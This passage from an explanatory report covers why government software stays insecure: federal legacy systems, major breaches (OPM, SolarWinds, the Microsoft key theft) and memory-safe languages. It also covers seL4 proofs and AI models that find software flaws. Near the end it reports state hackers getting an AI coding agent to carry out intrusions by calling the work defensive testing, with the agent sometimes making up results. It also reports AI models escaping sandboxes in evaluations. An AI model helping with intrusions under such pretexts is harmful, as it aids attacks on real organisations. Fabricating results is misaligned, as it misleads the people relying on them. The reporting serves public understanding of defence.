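The 11 systems cost an average of about $69 million a year each. Suppose an agency could replace one for $300 million, spread over five years, and then run the new one for $29 million a year. For the first five years its annual bill would rise from $69 million to $129 million. After that it would save $40 million a year, so it would take another seven and a half years to recover the $300 million. That is twelve and a half years in total, and few senior officials stay in their jobs that long.

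Congress also funds most agencies one year at a time, and between 1997 and 2025 it never passed all its regular spending bills on time. The stopgap laws it passes instead usually let agencies continue existing work but not start anything new. An agency can therefore keep paying for an old system almost automatically, while a replacement needs new approval every year.

In 2017 Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund to get around this. It put in $175 million at first and another $1 billion in 2021, together less than 1.5 percent of what agencies planned to spend on upkeep in 2025 alone. Agencies expected 24 of the funded projects to save about $756 million, but GAO found savings of only about $14.8 million by December 2023. Closing a security hole can be worthwhile even if it saves no money, though, and from 2021 the fund gave priority to urgent security gaps.

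Montgomery also blames purchasing rules that favour small repairs over replacement. He describes agencies running three or four layers of technology from different generations. Different contractors and staff manage each layer, he says, often without a shared map of how the layers connect. His article is an opinion piece with few examples, but GAO's audits are consistent with his account. The Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control projects took more than 12 years on average once planned, and 105 of its 138 systems were unsustainable or might become so.

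Officials also leave old systems in place because they reasonably fear that replacing them will fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to replace its medical records system since 2001. It abandoned three attempts and paused the fourth in 2023, after introducing the new system at five hospitals, where doctors and patients complained about it. An official who starts such a project risks public embarrassment, whereas one who leaves the old system alone will probably retire before anyone breaks into it.

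Responsibility for government systems is scattered. OMB sets policy, NIST writes the standards, CISA can give orders to civilian agencies, and the head of each agency answers for its systems. Dozens of subcommittees in each house of Congress share oversight. In 2016, GAO asked OMB to make agencies identify which systems they needed to replace. OMB drafted the guidance but never issued it. In February 2024, OMB said it planned no further guidance on legacy systems, and a month later it declared the recommendation closed. GAO disagreed, and by 2025 it was asking Congress to require modernisation plans instead. The definition of "legacy" also varies. The Defense Department uses the word for systems due to retire within three years, so its 60-year-old contract system, which has no modernisation plan, might not qualify.

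Shortages of skilled staff make every part of this harder. Eight of the 11 systems use old programming languages such as COBOL, and agencies often pay extra for the shrinking number of people who know these languages. Agencies also need specialists in modern systems to design replacements, but private companies can pay those specialists more.

By February 2025, agencies had modernised 28 of the 65 systems they had listed in 2019 as most in need of it, but they had not started on three. *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the government is retiring the website where agencies publish risk ratings for their technology projects. The public may soon find it harder to follow agencies' progress as a result, though GAO had just found that the ratings were often too optimistic.

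### What FISMA measures

Congress passed the main law on federal computer security, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), in 2002 and revised it in 2014. Each agency must list its systems, rate how much harm a break-in to each would do, and apply the matching protections from NIST's catalogue. A senior official must formally accept the remaining risk before a system goes into use. Every year the agency's inspector general, a legally independent internal auditor, grades its whole security programme on a five-level scale, on which level four normally counts as effective. GAO reported in January 2022 that only seven of 23 civilian agencies had earned an effective rating for fiscal year 2020.

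The grades mostly describe whether an agency has a security policy, follows it and measures the results. They do not show whether an intruder is already inside its systems, and a good overall grade can hide one weak system that connects to all the others. This may partly explain how NASA could do well on the federal checklist while reporting more security failures than anyone else.

In the law's early years, much of the work was paperwork. John Streufert, the State Department's head of information security, told Congress in 2009 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of security documents, or $1,400 a page. He had started scanning its computers every few days instead and grading each office on the flaws found. By the department's own scoring, this cut the risk by about 90 percent in a year. GAO later pointed out that the scans covered only Windows machines,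 and in 2014 Russian hackers still got into the department's unclassified email. But offices did fix the flaws they were graded on, which they had apparently not done when the work was mostly paperwork.

### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources department, kept the forms that people fill in to get a security clearance. These forms run to more than 100 pages, with questions about debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign friends.

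The inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had been reporting serious weaknesses in its security management since 2007. In a November 2014 report, he found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, and advised the director to consider shutting them down. OPM kept them running because it needed them. None of the 47 required users to log in with a government smart card, and OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases. Yet in the same report, the inspector general gave OPM credit for a planned reorganisation and downgraded his finding on security management from a "material weakness" to a "significant deficiency".

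By then, intruders had copied many of the clearance files. In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security had warned OPM of a hacker in its network. OPM's staff watched him for two months, much as Stoll had watched Hess, and then removed him. But three weeks before they did so, a second hacker had logged in with a contractor's stolen password, and the staff missed him. He took clearance files that summer, personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM found him in April 2015. The thefts exposed clearance records on 21.5 million people, including relatives and others named on the forms, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. American officials blamed China.

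OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told Congress that some of the systems were too old to encrypt. A Homeland Security official testified that encryption would not have helped, because the intruder had a valid login. Requiring a smart card to log in would have been a much bigger obstacle, and it was feasible. After the theft became public, the White House ordered a 30-day "sprint", and civilian agencies raised the share of users who needed a smart card or something similar to log in from 42 to 72 percent by the end of July. The technology had been available for years, so OPM had mainly lacked someone who insisted on using it.

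### SolarWinds

In 2020 agencies let intruders in by installing a software update, which is what auditors tell them to do. SolarWinds, a Texas company, made Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network and so has access to much of it. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds and put its own code into Orion updates, which the company digitally signed and began sending out in March. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The Russians then chose their targets and, by the White House's count, broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

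The hidden code waited for up to two weeks before it contacted its makers. The government's own detection system, Einstein, looked mainly for known hostile traffic, so it missed the code's traffic, which was new. The Justice Department noticed something odd on a trial copy of Orion in May 2020, as Wired reported three years later, but neither the department nor the companies it consulted found the cause. In December a private security firm, FireEye, found the code after somebody registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

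No agency could realistically have checked Orion's code line by line. But CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the hidden code. Such a firewall would have applied Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a program should have no more access than it needs, although CISA warned that some agencies could not have run Orion that way. Few agencies had thought much about their suppliers. Two days after the news broke, GAO published an audit of how 23 agencies managed the risk of buying compromised technology. Fourteen had fully adopted none of the seven basic practices GAO looked for.

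### One key to the government's email

Microsoft runs email for much of the federal government. When users log in, Microsoft's servers issue a token, a small file that proves who they are, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a token for any user.

In 2023 a Chinese hacking group used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com, and had meant to retire it by 2021. The key should not have worked for government mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to.

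The State Department discovered the theft in June 2023 because it had written its own alert for unusual access and paid for Microsoft's more expensive licence, which included detailed logs that cheaper licences lacked. Microsoft has never established how the group obtained the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private specialists, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other big cloud companies replaced their keys automatically, but Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them after a replacement caused an outage in 2021. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, who were then investigating Salt Typhoon.

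A dissatisfied agency could not easily switch vendors. The research firm Omdia estimated in 2021 that Microsoft supplied about 85 percent of the government's office software. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had offered agencies free security upgrades after the SolarWinds hack, and that many later paid to keep them because switching would have been expensive and disruptive. Microsoft said it had made the offer in response to an urgent request from the Biden administration.

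Moving email to a large cloud company was probably still sensible for most agencies. Few could hire the people to protect a mail server as well as Microsoft normally does, and OPM had failed to defend its own systems. But one mistake by the supplier can expose all these agencies at once, and they have to rely on the supplier to find it.

### A smaller CISA

CISA was supposed to make up for some of these weaknesses. It hunts for intruders on civilian agencies' networks, helps remove them, and can order every civilian agency to install an urgent patch. CISA had roughly 3,400 staff at the start of President Trump's second term and had lost about 1,000 by September 2026, according to Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*. House Democrats wanted the agency to assess whether it still had the people to do its job. CISA was trying to recruit hundreds of people,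 while its own budget plan included further cuts.

The administration said that CISA had strayed into policing online speech and should return to its core work. But the cuts removed 1,000 people, far more than ever worked on misinformation. They cannot explain the three breaches, which happened earlier, and no public investigation has yet tied any breach to the cuts. They do, however, make it harder for agencies without their own specialists to borrow some from CISA.

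### The breaches of November 2026

Several American agencies had already suffered attacks in 2026. In August criminals used ransomware to attack a system where the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives kept information about the targets of its investigations. In October hackers took down a platform that all the federal bankruptcy courts use. Reports of attacks then came in almost daily in the second half of November, though some are much better established than others.

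The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, confirmed that someone had gained access to a "limited subset" of its systems. Investigators had found no evidence of access to its main databases (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). An internal email at the Agriculture Department described a security incident, but DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026, *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*) could not establish who was behind it or whether anything had been taken. The department shut down several systems, including some that handle payments to and from farmers (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*).

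CISA has confirmed that the problem is broader than a few departments, saying it had responded to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI tools against civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure. It would not say how many federal agencies had been affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

Reports of the most alarming break-ins rest mainly on unnamed sources:

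- **The FBI.** Hackers apparently got into the National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, missing people and criminal records that police across the country use. The FBI declined to comment, and the extent of the break-in was unclear, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). President Trump said it was "not good".
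- **The intelligence agencies.** The CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reportedly found a breach that exposed unclassified information. One source told DiMolfetta (2026), for *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, that it had not affected classified systems.
- **The Air Force.** Intruders reportedly used a software flaw to reach the controls of Cloud One, the service's main cloud platform. Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, says it was unclear who they were, how far they got or whether they took data.

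It is too early to assign causes, because none of these agencies has published a full account of how the intruders got in. Officials attributed a separate series of outages that month to maintenance. If the Air Force report is right, it weakens the idea that agencies only need to replace their old systems, because Cloud One is a modern platform. It was meant to bring scattered applications together, which makes its controls a valuable target.

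### Britain

Britain's record suggests that America's annual budget fights are only part of the explanation. Britain's Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, and a government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass them. Yet in January 2025 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the government for Parliament, found many of the same problems.

Independent assessors examined 58 critical government systems and found serious gaps, including several poorly developed basic protections. Departments were running at least 228 legacy systems. They rated 28 percent of these as high-risk and had no fully funded plan for about half of the 228. One in three cyber security jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff, mainly because the civil service paid less than private employers. Ministers had promised in 2022 to harden the government's critical functions significantly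 by 2025, but the UK's National Audit Office said they would miss that target.

The independent assessments were an improvement, since departments had largely judged their own security until 2023. The new assessments were much bleaker than the departments' own. In January 2026 the government announced a £210 million plan with a central unit to coordinate the work, and conceded that it would not keep its promise to make the whole public sector resilient by 2030.

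On the night of 26 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion attempt and began taking services offline. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Several services were still down, but the department was paying pensions and benefits as normal and had found no evidence that personal data had been compromised. It did not say who was responsible.

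## Where software did become harder to break into

Windows, the main web browsers and mobile phones are much harder to break into than they were in 2000. Their makers were at the same disadvantage against attackers as other software companies, and the law seldom made them pay for flaws, so their record helps test explanations for why other software stayed insecure.

### Microsoft after 2002

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in 14 hours through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. A patch had been available for a month. Nimda, which spread through email, shared folders and websites, followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised businesses hit by both worms to start looking for another web server. Buyers usually can't judge a program's security in advance, but these buyers had seen IIS fail twice in one summer, and its main rival, Apache,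 was free.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, wrote to every employee that if they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". His reason, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft's About-Face*, was that great features wouldn't matter unless customers trusted the software. Gates cited a change that stopped viruses in Outlook as an example of progress, but The Register wrote that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get Microsoft to make it. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, called this the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company.

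Microsoft did spend money on security. According to a New York Times report cited in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, 7,000 programmers were to stop development for February 2002 and train in security. At $150,000 a year per programmer, that month would have cost nearly $90 million.

The company then turned the exercise into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Steve Lipner, who had cancelled Digital's highly secure system in 1990, helped to run it. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe six stages:

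1. During planning, a central security team assigns the product an adviser.
2. During design, the programmers list every part of the product that an outsider can reach, and work out what an attacker could do with each. This is called threat modelling.
3. While they write the code, they follow rules that prevent common mistakes, scan the code with automatic tools and feed the program malformed data to see if it breaks, which is called fuzzing.
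4. During customer trials, they stop and review the code again, including old code they have not changed.
5. Two to six months before completion, the central team decides whether the product is ready.
6. After release, they study each reported flaw to find out why they missed it.

Threat modelling would probably have caught the movemail flaw of the 1980s, because someone would have had to ask what would happen if a user moved a file into the systems area. Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable step, and valued hiring people to break in at the end of development much less. The team believed that if such a test found many flaws, the earlier stages had failed and fixing only those flaws would not be enough.

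Under the SDL, the reviewers were Microsoft employees who were involved from the start and could advise against a release. Orange Book evaluations differed mainly in that the reviewers were outsiders and often arrived late.

Early results were good. Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to go through most of the process, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 had. Its version of IIS, the program Code Red had attacked, received one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard still thought it too early for firm conclusions. Bulletins are a crude measure, since a single bulletin can cover several flaws and the count depends on how hard outsiders look.

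In August 2003, the Blaster worm exploited a flaw that months of review had missed in Windows Server 2003. But Microsoft had built that system with a compiler that added a check for overwritten memory, so the worm crashed machines running it instead of taking them over.

None of this helped people with older software. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw in Microsoft's database program that the company had patched six months earlier. The first products to go through the whole SDL came out in November 2005, almost four years after the memo (Microsoft 2005).

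### Writing past the end of a buffer

Code Red, Slammer and Blaster all exploited the same kind of flaw, a mistake in how a program handles a buffer. A *buffer* is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for some data. Suppose a login program reserves eight bytes for a user's name and uses the ninth to record whether the user is an administrator, where 0 means no and any other value means yes.

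| Name typed | Bytes 1–8 | Byte 9 |
|---|---|---|
| alice | alice | 0 |
| aaaaaaaaa | aaaaaaaa | a |

In C, the language most operating systems are written in, a standard copying function keeps copying until the input ends, even if it runs out of room. Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes for a user's name and uses the ninth to record whether the user is an administrator. Someone who types nine letters overwrites the ninth byte, and the program treats them as an administrator. More often, intruders overwrite the address of the instruction the program will run next to make it run their own code.

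Programmers call this a *memory-safety* error. Another common one is "use after free", in which a program gives back a piece of memory and then keeps using it, even though it may now hold something else.

Some languages prevent both. They store a buffer's length with it and check the length when necessary, so an attempt to write a ninth letter stops the program, which is a nuisance but keeps the intruder out. Java also keeps track of memory while the program runs. This slows the program down, which is one reason developers kept writing operating systems in C and its successor C++. Rust, a newer language, does most of this tracking before the program runs. Its compiler follows which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and rejects a program that might use memory after giving it back.

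### Android's change of language

Google began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages around 2019. According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), memory-safety errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent in 2025. The count covers flaws in Google's own code and in the open-source code that Android includes. Google published the 2025 figure in November, before the year ended, but expected it to change little because patching a flaw normally takes up to 90 days.

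The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android flaws fell partly because other flaws became more common. Together, the shares and counts imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to more than 100 a year.

Google did this without rewriting most of the old code, because flaws are concentrated in new code. If people find and fix flaws at a steady rate, the share that remains after t years is

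e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With an average of 2.5 years, which Google used in a simulation, only 13.5 percent of the flaws are left after five years, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer than new code. With the longer lifetimes in a study of open-source software, it has 3.4 times fewer. A company that stops adding memory-safety errors will therefore see the total fall quickly even if it leaves the old code alone.

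The formula can't account for flaws that nobody has found. The flaw that EternalBlue exploited was in Windows XP, released in 2001, and remained there until 2017.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. The estimate rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and most of that code is new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the Rust code still has more than 100 times fewer flaws per line. The one flaw was in a program that decodes images, and Google caught it before release. It was in a block where programmers can turn off some of the language's checks. Such blocks make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code.

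Google also found that the safer language saved work. Reviewers spent about 25 percent less time on changes written in Rust than on those in C++, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. For most of computing's history, a company that wanted more security had to accept slower programs or later releases. With Rust, Google had a commercial reason to choose the safer option, although it first had to pay to train its programmers and connect the new code to the old.

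Android still has plenty of flaws. Its November 2026 updates fixed more than 200, including one that could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

### Sandboxes and automatic updates

Phones and browsers also limit what an intruder can do with a flaw. A *sandbox* is a set of restrictions that the operating system places on a program, so that whoever takes over the program gains little else. Google's Chrome browser has run web pages in sandboxes since 2008. The part that displays a page can't open the user's files, and has to get anything it needs through another part of the browser. Phones keep apps apart in a similar way, so a game can't normally read a banking app's data, whereas on most desktop computers any program can read nearly everything its user can.

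An attacker now needs one flaw to take over a web page and at least one more to escape the browser's sandbox. Anthropic said its AI model Claude Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that had to combine four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

This gives the defender an advantage that Brian lacked in Anderson's example, because patching any one of the four flaws breaks the whole exploit. If each flaw has a 5 percent chance of being fixed in any month, an exploit that needs one flaw has a 54 percent chance of still working after a year. An exploit that needs four has less than a 9 percent chance, unless the attacker has spare flaws to substitute.

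Sandboxes slow programs down. When Google used Rust to rewrite the small part of Chrome that draws QR codes, it decided this part no longer needed a sandbox, and the new code ran 20 times faster without one. A sandbox also doesn't protect whatever is inside it, such as the messages in a chat app that an intruder has taken over.

A patch only stops an exploit if people install it. Chrome has always updated itself without asking. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei studied how fast people moved to new versions of their browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97 percent of Chrome users had the latest version, compared with 85 percent for Firefox, which asked first, and 24 percent for Opera, whose users at the time had to download and install it themselves. Users of the three browsers probably cared about security to a similar degree.

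Apple can send an update to every supported iPhone on the same day. Google can do this for its own phones, but other manufacturers adapt Android to their phones and often take weeks or months longer. Since 2019 Google has been able to update some parts of Android directly, without waiting for them.

Automatic updates have their own dangers. The SolarWinds intruders got into government networks through one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports.

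### What exploits cost

Economists suggested long ago that the price of a flaw could measure how secure a product is. In 2012 Forbes published a broker's price list, in which an exploit for an iPhone sold for up to $250,000 and one for Adobe Reader, a document viewer, for as little as $5,000. In 2024 Crowdfense, which buys exploits for government customers, was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. American consumer prices rose by less than 40 percent over the same period.

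This fits with phones having become much harder to break into, but it doesn't prove it. The two prices were for different things, since Crowdfense wanted exploits that worked without the victim clicking on anything. Advertised prices are also partly marketing, and the amounts paid are usually secret. Demand has grown too, because more governments now buy spyware. Supply can also change suddenly, as it did in 2020, when another buyer, Zerodium, stopped accepting several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it was getting too many.

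The high price of exploits doesn't protect every user. A government that pays $7 million for an exploit and uses it on 700 people spends $10,000 per person, which is cheap for an intelligence service. Most criminals can't afford that, so they tend to trick phone users instead of breaking into their phones.

### A kernel with a proof

In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that covered both the design and the code of a program called seL4. Even the Orange Book's top class had not required a proof to cover the code. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls how they communicate. It descends from the security kernels of the 1970s.

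The main proof shows that seL4's 10,000 lines of C do exactly what its specification describes, which rules out buffer overflows, among other errors. Further proofs show that a program running on seL4 can't change or read another program's data without permission. *Formally verified* software has proofs like these, which a computer checks step by step.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11. At about 220 working days a year, the proof covered roughly four lines of code per person per day, no faster than the specialists of the 1970s and 1980s. The researchers had better tools, but they were also proving more, and they kept going until they had covered a whole, usable kernel. The kernel was only about 10 percent slower than an unverified competitor at passing messages,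 the operation that matters most for a microkernel's speed.

The seL4 project says that nobody has found an error in its verified code in more than 15 years of use. Its developers have found errors in the unverified parts, which suggests that the clean record isn't just due to a lack of searching. Outsiders spent six years of computer time trying to make another verified program, the CompCert compiler, produce wrong code, and the only mistakes they found came from parts that the proof didn't cover.

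Small size alone does not make a kernel secure. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that researchers have found critical flaws in three commercial operating systems that are also built on microkernels but lack a proof like seL4's.

### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency formerly called ARPA, used seL4 in a programme called HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. It hired a "red team" of professional hackers to attack a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The hackers had six weeks and all the source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. They also gained enough access to the helicopter that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

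DARPA's researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, much of it in a new memory-safe language. They proved that the rewritten software had no memory-safety errors and would ignore any command that didn't come from the real operator. The red team had another six weeks and couldn't get in.

Boeing's engineers could not rewrite all of the helicopter's software, so they changed how its parts fitted together, as *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains. They first ran the existing software unchanged on seL4, which by itself added no security. Then they split it into separate compartments with only the connections each one needed, and rewrote the most important parts, such as the one that checks commands from the ground. They left the camera software as it was, on an ordinary copy of Linux that they assumed had flaws.

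For the next test, DARPA gave the red team full control of that Linux compartment. The team could wreck the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the attack in the air with people on board. DARPA's *HACMS* reports two test pilots at the controls, whereas *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who didn't touch the controls.

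Six weeks of failed attacks are weaker evidence than the proof, since a better team might have succeeded, but they did test whether the researchers had overlooked something. The proof also left out a good deal. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't touch the aircraft. An attacker could still jam the radio. The camera could also send false pictures, so the component that received them had to check them.

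The kernel's proof has gaps too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code, another 1,200 that start the system up, and devices that can write directly to memory. The proof also doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. This last gap mattered in 2018, when researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that steal data by exploiting the way processors work ahead to save time. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list that formal proofs had been no defence because processors didn't behave as everyone had modelled them.

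Proofs also take a long time to extend to new hardware. Proofcraft (2026) reports that the kernel's security proofs for the 64-bit Arm processors found in most phones were not complete until August 2026, 17 years after the first proof for an older processor.

AI may change how much work such proofs take. *AlphaProof Code*, a November 2026 paper by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved important security properties of the code behind Signal, a messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 13 times as many as seL4 needed. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what the code should do and how the processor behaves.

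### What the successes have in common

The makers of Windows, Android, Chrome and the iPhone each control most of a platform. Google could choose which language its programmers used, Apple could decide what an app may do, and neither needed anyone else's agreement. Google credits its "control of developer ecosystems". These companies could also provide the safer compiler and smaller trusted core that Brian needed but could not install as a customer.

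Microsoft and Apple also risked losing customers if their products were insecure. Gates worried that customers would stop trusting Microsoft, and Apple advertises its phones as private. Equifax, by contrast, lost data about people who weren't its customers and so couldn't take their business elsewhere.

Companies like Google can also reach nearly every copy of their products, so an improvement costs them very little per copy. If Google spends $10 million on making Android safer, it spends a third of a cent for each of its roughly 3 billion devices. A company that has sold 500 hospital scanners would have to charge $20,000 per scanner to recover the same amount.

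Microsoft had most of these advantages before 2002 and made little use of them until the worms threatened its reputation. The improvement wasn't permanent. The board that investigated the 2023 theft of government email cited Gates's memo and concluded that the company had drifted away from it. By then most agencies would have found it hard to leave Microsoft, so the company had less reason to worry about disappointing them.

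HACMS does not fit the pattern, because market pressure did not lead Boeing to take part. DARPA paid for the research, and one company controlled the whole aircraft. The program's managers hoped that the armed forces would start demanding proofs from suppliers, who would then use the same skills to make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers. The Pentagon had similar hopes for the Orange Book.

All this supports the economic explanation of insecurity over the purely technical one. Companies with the right incentives and enough control made break-ins far more expensive, though attackers kept some advantage, since intelligence services still get into iPhones. The companies did this mostly without being legally required to, which gives some support to opponents of regulation. But that argument applies only to products whose makers have similar incentives and control.

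### Hospitals, factories and old business software

A hospital scanner may last 15 years and often runs an ordinary version of Windows. Microsoft can publish a patch, but the hospital usually has to wait until the scanner's maker has checked that the machine still works safely with it. The maker has already been paid and may prefer to sell a new model. In 2017 WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's health service, according to the National Audit Office. Since 2023 American law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to have a plan for patching them, but hospitals will be using older devices for years.

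In a factory, the main obstacle to patching is the cost of stopping production. A plant that earns $50,000 an hour would lose $2.4 million a year by shutting down for four hours each month to install patches. Many plants therefore wait for an annual shutdown, which leaves a new flaw open for six months on average. Managers also have good reason to fear a bad patch, since a controller that restarts at the wrong moment can damage machinery or injure someone.

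Cars show how much difference easy updates can make. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a reporter was driving it on a highway. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed USB sticks to their owners, who had to install the new software themselves or take the car to a dealer.

Old business software is often worse off than either, because it may have only one user. An insurer whose claims system was custom-written in 1990 can't share the cost of rewriting it with anyone, and the company that wrote it may no longer exist. Governments have the same problem with their old systems.

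Fisher and her colleagues think proving software correct could become a very good investment in some industries if companies had to pay for the damage caused by flaws in their software. Without liability, regulation or pressure from insurers, they expect full proofs to remain too expensive for many products.

For equipment whose software nobody will rewrite, the approach used on the helicopter may be a cheaper option. The changes didn't fix the security flaws in its camera software, but they stopped that software from affecting anything important. A hospital can do part of this itself by putting its scanners on a separate network that accepts only the connections they need. But it can't divide up the software inside a scanner, because that requires the source code and the manufacturer's engineers.

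## How AI changes the finding and fixing of flaws

Until recently, even a manufacturer with all the source code had to use specialists to search it for flaws, and a thorough search could take weeks. AI models can now do much of that work. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, attackers and defenders can both search far more than before. But a flaw that a defender finds still needs a patch, and somebody has to install that patch.

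### How a model searches code

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview searches for flaws in software. A person gives the model a program and a short instruction. With little further help, the model reads the code, looks for places where the program might fail, tests them and returns a report.

In the login program that sets aside eight bytes for a user's name, a model might find that nothing checks the name's length before the program copies it. The model then writes a test with a longer name and runs the program under a memory checker, a tool that reports any attempt to write outside the allotted space. If the checker reports one, the flaw is real. If it doesn't, perhaps because another part of the program has already shortened the name, the model looks for a different flaw.

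Models detect flaws much better when they can run the program. Mosk cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models that only read code were poor at detecting flaws, and every false report wastes a programmer's time. Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm because they crash the program or set off the checker. The movemail flaw would have been harder to confirm because movemail worked as written. To see the problem, a model would have to work out that ordinary users weren't meant to put files in the systems area.

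Mythos's ability to find flaws came with better reasoning about code and more capacity to work alone. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this, so other companies that build better programming models will probably get the same ability. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had found its first flaw in real software in late 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the SQLite database program that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be patched. A month later DARPA finished a two-year competition in which AI systems also wrote patches for the flaws they found.

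### Attacks on an undefended network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its results for Mythos in April 2026. Mythos solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. The institute also built a simulated company network. A complete attack on it, from first exploration to full control, required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, averaged 16.

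The test networks had no active defenders trying to spot the intruder or lock it out. Even weak monitoring adds up over 32 steps. If a defender had a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, an intruder who could otherwise complete the attack would stay hidden to the end only about 19 percent of the time. Britain's NCSC observed in March 2026 that AI models tended to attack noisily and were fairly easy to detect, though this helps only on networks that someone is monitoring.

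Later models did better, and by July 2026 the strongest American models completed the whole attack in six or seven of every ten attempts. The leading ones averaged 28.5 steps, though the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would face. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once. It is an *open-weight* model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, so on this test the downloadable models were about five months behind. The gap was wider on a harder test, in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

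Spies were already using AI for hacking before models became this capable. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state group. The hackers got Anthropic's coding agent to help by telling it that the work was defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and the hackers had to check the agent's results because it sometimes made them up.

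### Project Glasswing

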